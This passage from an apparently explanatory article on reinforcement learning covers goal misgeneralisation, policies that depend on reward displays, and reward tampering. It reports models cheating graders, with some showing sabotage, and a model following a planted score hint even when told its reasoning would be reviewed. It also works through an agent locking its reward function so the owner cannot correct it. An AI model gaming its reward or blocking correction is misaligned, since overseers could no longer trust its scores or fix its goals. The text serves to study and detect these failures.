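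| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Both methods also outperformed imitation in every test with two other models. Self-reflection helped most with planning under constraints, such as a travel budget. The agent still failed more than 90% of the website tasks, despite large relative gains.

Some of the improvement could have come from imitating explanations alone. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on its own explanations of the expert's actions, written without trying any alternatives. Its score fell from 47.3 to 25.0 on WebShop and from 80.5 to 74.2 on ALFWorld. The observed consequences therefore seem to matter, because without them the model can invent false reasons.

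Self-reflection worked best with two to four alternative actions per state. With many more, some of the alternatives would also have succeeded, which weakened the contrast with the expert's action. World modelling doesn't depend on this contrast and kept improving with more alternatives.

Early experience also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On WebShop, early experience with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation with all of them. Three of the benchmarks had rewards that allowed further training with GRPO. On these, models that started from early experience finished ahead of models that started from imitation, and on ALFWorld their lead grew during this training.

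## How these designs fail and how to detect it

A policy can score well in training by following the wrong signal. If two signals always agree during training, the score doesn't show which one the policy uses, and the mistake appears only when the signals later disagree. This can happen with a charging light, an error message or a display of the reward itself.

### A cue that matched the reward

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels. Reaching the coin ended the level and gave a reward of 10, which was the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The policy received only the screen image, with no reward input and no memory.

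They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

The training images showed the agent reaching the coin, so they contained everything needed to identify the reward. But the agent's position predicted the reward equally well. A reward model could have used either cue and predicted the reward perfectly on new levels of the same kind, so testing it on held-out episodes would not have revealed which cue it used.

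The agent might also have been heading for the wall at the end of each level. To check this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The critic had learned a different cue from the policy and gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. Across 950 images, its estimates hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. Inspecting the critic therefore doesn't reliably show what the policy follows.

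In another of their experiments, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Either choice is consistent with the training rewards, which didn't distinguish colour from shape. A designer who cares which one the agent follows has to include training examples where only one of them leads to the reward.

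A designer can detect this failure by separating the cue from the reward at evaluation. In the easy corridor, the charging light came on only in cell 5, so the designer should power the left-hand dock instead. A policy that uses the light drives right, finds the light off, crosses to the left-hand dock and earns 3, while a policy that follows position stays in cell 5 and earns 0.

A low return doesn't identify the cause of a failure, because the agent may have got stuck. The designer should record where the agent ended up as well as what it earned. A baseline for accidental successes also helps. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it. Their agent missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

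### How many counterexamples training needs

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Mazes required more variation. They started with cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, but the agent kept using location as a cue until the area was quite large.

A few counterexamples may change the training score too little to matter. Suppose the left-hand dock has the power in 1% of training episodes. A policy that always drives right and stays there averages $0.99 \times 7 = 6.93$. A policy that crosses over when the light stays dark averages $6.93 + 0.01 \times 3 = 6.96$. Training noise can easily hide this 0.4% difference. If the left-hand dock always has the power after deployment, the first policy earns 0 and the second earns 3.

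*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the cue and the goal are separated in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels. A policy that follows the cue can lose at most $\alpha$ on average, so a learner that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return may end up with such a policy whenever $\alpha \le \varepsilon$.

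They propose training for the worst level instead of the average one. The regret of a policy in a level $\theta$ is the best possible return there minus the policy's own return, and the learner looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[\, \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta) \right]$$

If the cheese is usually in a corner of the maze, a policy that runs to the corner has no regret in most levels and large regret in the few where the cheese is elsewhere. The method therefore trains on those few levels more often. When the policy can observe the whole level, a solution within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ under any mix of the available levels.

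Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds. With ordinary training, agents in two of them followed the wrong cue until about 10% of the levels separated that cue from the goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer such levels. The strongest version was given the best possible return for each level, and it worked at every nonzero share they tested, down to 0.001%.

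A learner that doesn't know the best possible return has to estimate it from the best return it has achieved so far. This made one regret-based method do worse than ordinary training in the most complex grid world. The approach also needs correct rewards in unusual levels, where a designer's reward function is often least reliable.

If the new levels come without rewards, the learner needs another source of information. *CoinRun* (Armstrong et al., 2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the levels with moved coins but never received a reward there. Its algorithm compared the new images with rewarded and unrewarded ones from training. The observations could not show which of two possible reward functions was right, just as the coloured lights could not show which machine the learner had. One extra bit of information settled this. A more cautious version without this bit maximised the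 average of the two functions.

These experiments don't show how common the failure is. Shah, Varma and colleagues note in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) that they designed many of their examples to produce it. They call for estimates of how often a feature that stays fixed in training leads to the failure when it varies afterwards. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more systematic. It tests agents from over 100 training pipelines, each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and aims to predict an agent's behaviour from how it was trained, including the order of the training stages. Until such predictions are reliable, a designer has to test each policy separately.

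### A policy that depends on the display

A policy with a reward input can come to depend on the channel that displays the reward. Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, proposed a way to measure this:

1. Train a policy that receives the previous step's reward as part of its observation, with a recurrent network or a transformer so that it can keep track of its return.
2. After training, change the displayed reward so that it no longer matches the original one.
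3. Measure how well the policy does on the original reward and on the new, displayed one.

If the policy still does well on the original reward only, or does badly on both, Hubinger would conclude that its parameters specify the goal. If it does well only on the displayed reward, it takes its goal from the display. He suggests comparing it with a policy that receives no rewards and with one that receives a list of the reward each possible action would earn next. The latter could choose the largest number without learning anything else about the task. He also suggests adding noise to the display, or passing the reward through a randomly initialised neural network before displaying it.

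On the two-armed machine without a lamp, a trained policy depends strongly on the display, staying with an arm after a 1 and switching after a 0. When the display is reversed, losing pulls show 1 and winning pulls show 0. If the first pull wins, the policy switches to the losing arm and stays there. If the first pull loses, it stays on the losing arm. The policy averages only 0.5 in real payments, while the displayed numbers add up to 9.5 on average. A policy that ignored the display would average 5 in real payments.

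This doesn't show that the policy pursues high numbers on the display. The display was the only evidence in training of which arm gave the reward, so a policy that pursued the reward itself would be fooled in the same way. A designer could add a lamp as a second signal and test which one the policy follows when they differ. But if the lamp and the display always matched in training, this repeats the CoinRun problem, because following either signal fits the training rewards.

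Making the display fail in some training episodes while the lamp stays correct can reduce the dependence. The learner should still score the policy on real payments. Training then favors policies that check one signal against the other.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related test on a language model. The prompt gives the model an instruction and, in a field labelled as reward, a hint that it would score better by answering with an odd number instead. The paper reports that a version of the model from late in its capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early version or OpenAI's released model o3 did.

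The model increasingly followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but didn't exploit it when the field was called "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just following any conspicuous hint. The late version sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

In Hubinger's proposal, the policy would receive a reward display throughout training, while the toy test measures how a model responds to text about scoring. A designer whose model has tool outputs or test results in its context can run a similar test by planting a false score there.

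### Tampering with the reward

Reward tampering means changing the process that computes or reports the reward. By contrast, a model that exploits a badly written reward leaves that process intact. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes such a model as satisfying the letter but not necessarily the spirit of its training.

Tom Everitt and his colleagues used causal diagrams to work out which designs give an agent an incentive to tamper. An agent has an incentive to change something if its actions can affect it and the change would raise the quantity the agent uses to choose actions.

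Suppose the easy corridor has a switch in cell 1. When the robot arrives there, the switch rewrites the reward function so that every later move earns 10. A planning robot knows this and has eight moves. The best choice depends on which reward function it uses to score the futures it simulates:

| Reward function used for scoring | Drive right and stay | Go to the switch first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
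| The one in force at each future step | 7 | 60 | Switch |
| The one in force now | 7 | at most 3 | Right |

The second row is the design from *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. The robot can predict that the switch would change its reward function, but it scores the plan with its present function, so the change doesn't improve the score.

This design can create a different incentive, to stop the designer from correcting the reward. Suppose the owner plans to move the reward to the left-hand dock after the third move, and the robot can spend its first move locking the reward function. By the present function, the robot earns 6 if it uses the lock but only 2 if it doesn't, because it leaves for the other dock once the reward moves. A planner that anticipates this change in its behaviour therefore uses the lock. A planner that assumes it will keep following the present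 function expects 7 without the lock, so it has no reason to use it. The assumption is false, but a planner that makes it leaves the owner free to change the reward.

An agent can also tamper with the inputs to the reward function. If the function scores camera images, even the present function gives as much reward for a picture of a lit dock in front of the lens as for charging. Everitt proposes scoring the agent's estimate of the actual state instead, which works only if that estimate distinguishes a picture from a dock. If the designer updates a reward model from people's answers, the agent may also have a reason to influence those answers.

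A learner such as Q-learning or REINFORCE doesn't need to predict any of this. If random exploration takes the robot to the switch, the learner receives a large return and makes the same moves more likely. If the robot never reaches the switch, no update favours going there. So an incentive to tamper in the design is a reason to test for tampering, but it doesn't establish that a particular trained policy will tamper.

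Some tampering takes several steps, and only the last one is rewarded. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner of Google DeepMind discusses a method for such cases called MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). The learner uses a person's judgement of whether an action is generally a good one, instead of crediting the action with the rewards that follow later. The robot's first move towards the switch would then get no credit for the later 60 points unless the person approved of it. However, the robot may not learn a useful long plan if the person doesn't see the value of the plan's first steps.

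To detect tampering, the designer can keep a second set of sensors and a second copy of the reward calculation where the agent can't reach them. If the reported reward rises while the protected one stays flat or falls, the agent may be tampering. The designer can also add a harmless switch that changes only the reported reward, and check whether the agent uses it more often as training goes on.

### Whether trained policies seek reward

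Researchers disagree about whether training tends to produce policies that pursue reward. Sam Ringer and Alex Turner argue that people misread the role of reward. In policy-gradient training, the learner uses the reward only to strengthen whatever computation led to the action. If a robot reaches the live dock by looking for the light, the update strengthens its tendency to look for the light. A policy that reasoned about how to increase its reward would take the same actions and get the same update, so the reward alone gives no reason to expect such a policy.

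Turner adds that training can only reinforce behaviour the agent has tried. Suppose an agent has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1, and a maze contains a blueberry worth 100. If the agent can foresee that eating the blueberry would change what it pursues, it may stay out of the maze and never receive the update. He also compares training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them with many other goals.

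Paul Christiano replies that gradient descent usually selects policies that earn more reward. A policy that understands its situation well and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to do better than one that tries to complete the task. He thinks they would be equivalent only if the reward matched the task perfectly, which is very hard to arrange. He also finds the comparison with people weak, because human brains seem to contain much more than a system trained on reward.

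Errors in the grader can make training favour a policy that exploits them. Suppose two policies can each solve 80% of a set of programming tasks, and in a tenth of the remaining tasks, a wrong program can pass the tests. A policy that only tries to solve the tasks has an average reward of 0.80, while one that also looks for ways to pass the tests with wrong programs averages 0.82. Training favours the second policy, if exploration finds it. With a perfect grader, both would average 0.80, which removes this reason to favour the second.

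Other replies question the blueberry example. They argue that an agent that can predict how an update would change it can presumably also predict the large reward, and that a planner that scores futures by predicted reward would go for the blueberry. Turner answers in part that he expects agents to care about reward, but as a secondary value.

Knowing the training algorithm is also not enough to tell how reward affects a policy's choices. In recurrent meta-reinforcement learning, the outer algorithm only updates parameters, but the frozen policies it produces still respond to new rewards, so reward directly guides their choices.

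Ringer and Turner seem right that a high training score doesn't prove that a policy pursues reward. Christiano's argument is stronger when graders make mistakes and the policy can work out how they operate. These conditions fit many language models better than they fit a robot in a corridor.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The results on reward hints support part of Christiano's view, since the model followed information about scoring more often after more training, but they don't settle why. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one participant argues that only a model close to seeking reward within the current episode would cheat so openly, because a model with a hidden long-term goal would avoid revealing itself. The reply is that a model with a hidden long-term goal might also cheat if it expected no serious retraining as a result. The model's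 written reasoning was too long and convoluted to decide between the two explanations.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises two studies of models that learn to cheat their graders. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents and in Anthropic's production coding environments. Models that learned to cheat also showed strong misalignment in other tests, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, or changing the training prompts each removed the misalignment.

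In 2026, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models on competitive programming tasks. The models cheated consistently, but the wider misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. Both studies confirm that training rewards cheating when the grader allows it. But a model can learn to cheat as a habit without aiming to obtain reward in general.

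The useful measurement for designers is how a policy behaves when scoring well and doing the task require different actions. They can measure this without settling the dispute, and can repeat the measurement after each stage of training.

### Wiring faults

Some failures that look like a wrong goal come from ordinary software bugs, such as a reward that arrives a step late. Suppose the same stay-or-switch policy on the two-armed machine receives each reward one pull late, with a 0 after the first pull. If it starts on the good arm, it pulls that arm on pulls 1, 4, 7 and 10 and earns 4. If it starts on the bad arm, it pulls the good arm on pulls 2, 5 and 8 and earns 3. The average is 3.5, compared with 9.5 without the bug and 5 for a policy that ignores the reward.

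The same fault in the learner can go unnoticed on an easy task. If Q-learning credits each reward in the easy corridor to the move after the one that earned it, the robot still learns to drive right and stay at the dock. The designer should therefore run a scripted episode with one non-zero reward at a known moment, and check which action that reward is paired with in both the policy's input and the learner's data.

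A change of scale is another common fault. Many learners normalise rewards during training, as Langosco and colleagues did. This did not harm their frozen policy, which had no reward input, but a policy that takes reward as input needs it on the same scale as in training. In Wind, where an agent can infer its distance from the goal as $-\ln r$, a reward of 0.61 means a distance of about 0.5. If the software halves the reward, the inferred distance becomes about 1.2, and the agent looks for the goal in the wrong place. The designer should save the normalisation constants with the policy's parameters and keep them fixed in use.

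Recording a missing reward as zero can mislead both the policy and the learner, as it did after the manufacturer removed the dock meters. A separate input that marks missing rewards lets the policy distinguish them from real zeros, provided that the policy encounters missing rewards in training.

### A checklist of tests

The wiring tests should come first, because they take little effort and the faults they detect can be mistaken for the other faults. Each remaining test applies only to designs that have the part it checks.

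| Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Replay a scripted episode with one known reward | The reward appears beside the wrong action or on the wrong scale |
| Send a true zero and then a missing reward | The policy or the learner receives the same input for both |
| Disconnect any signal that will be absent in use | The return falls below that of a policy trained without the signal |
| Move the reward away from cues that accompanied it in training | The agent skilfully reaches the cue and misses the reward |
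| Reverse the displayed reward | The displayed total stays high while the real return falls |
| Compare the reported reward with a protected measurement | The reported reward rises and the protected one doesn't |
| Have people check a sample of the highest-scoring episodes | The policy scored well without doing the task |
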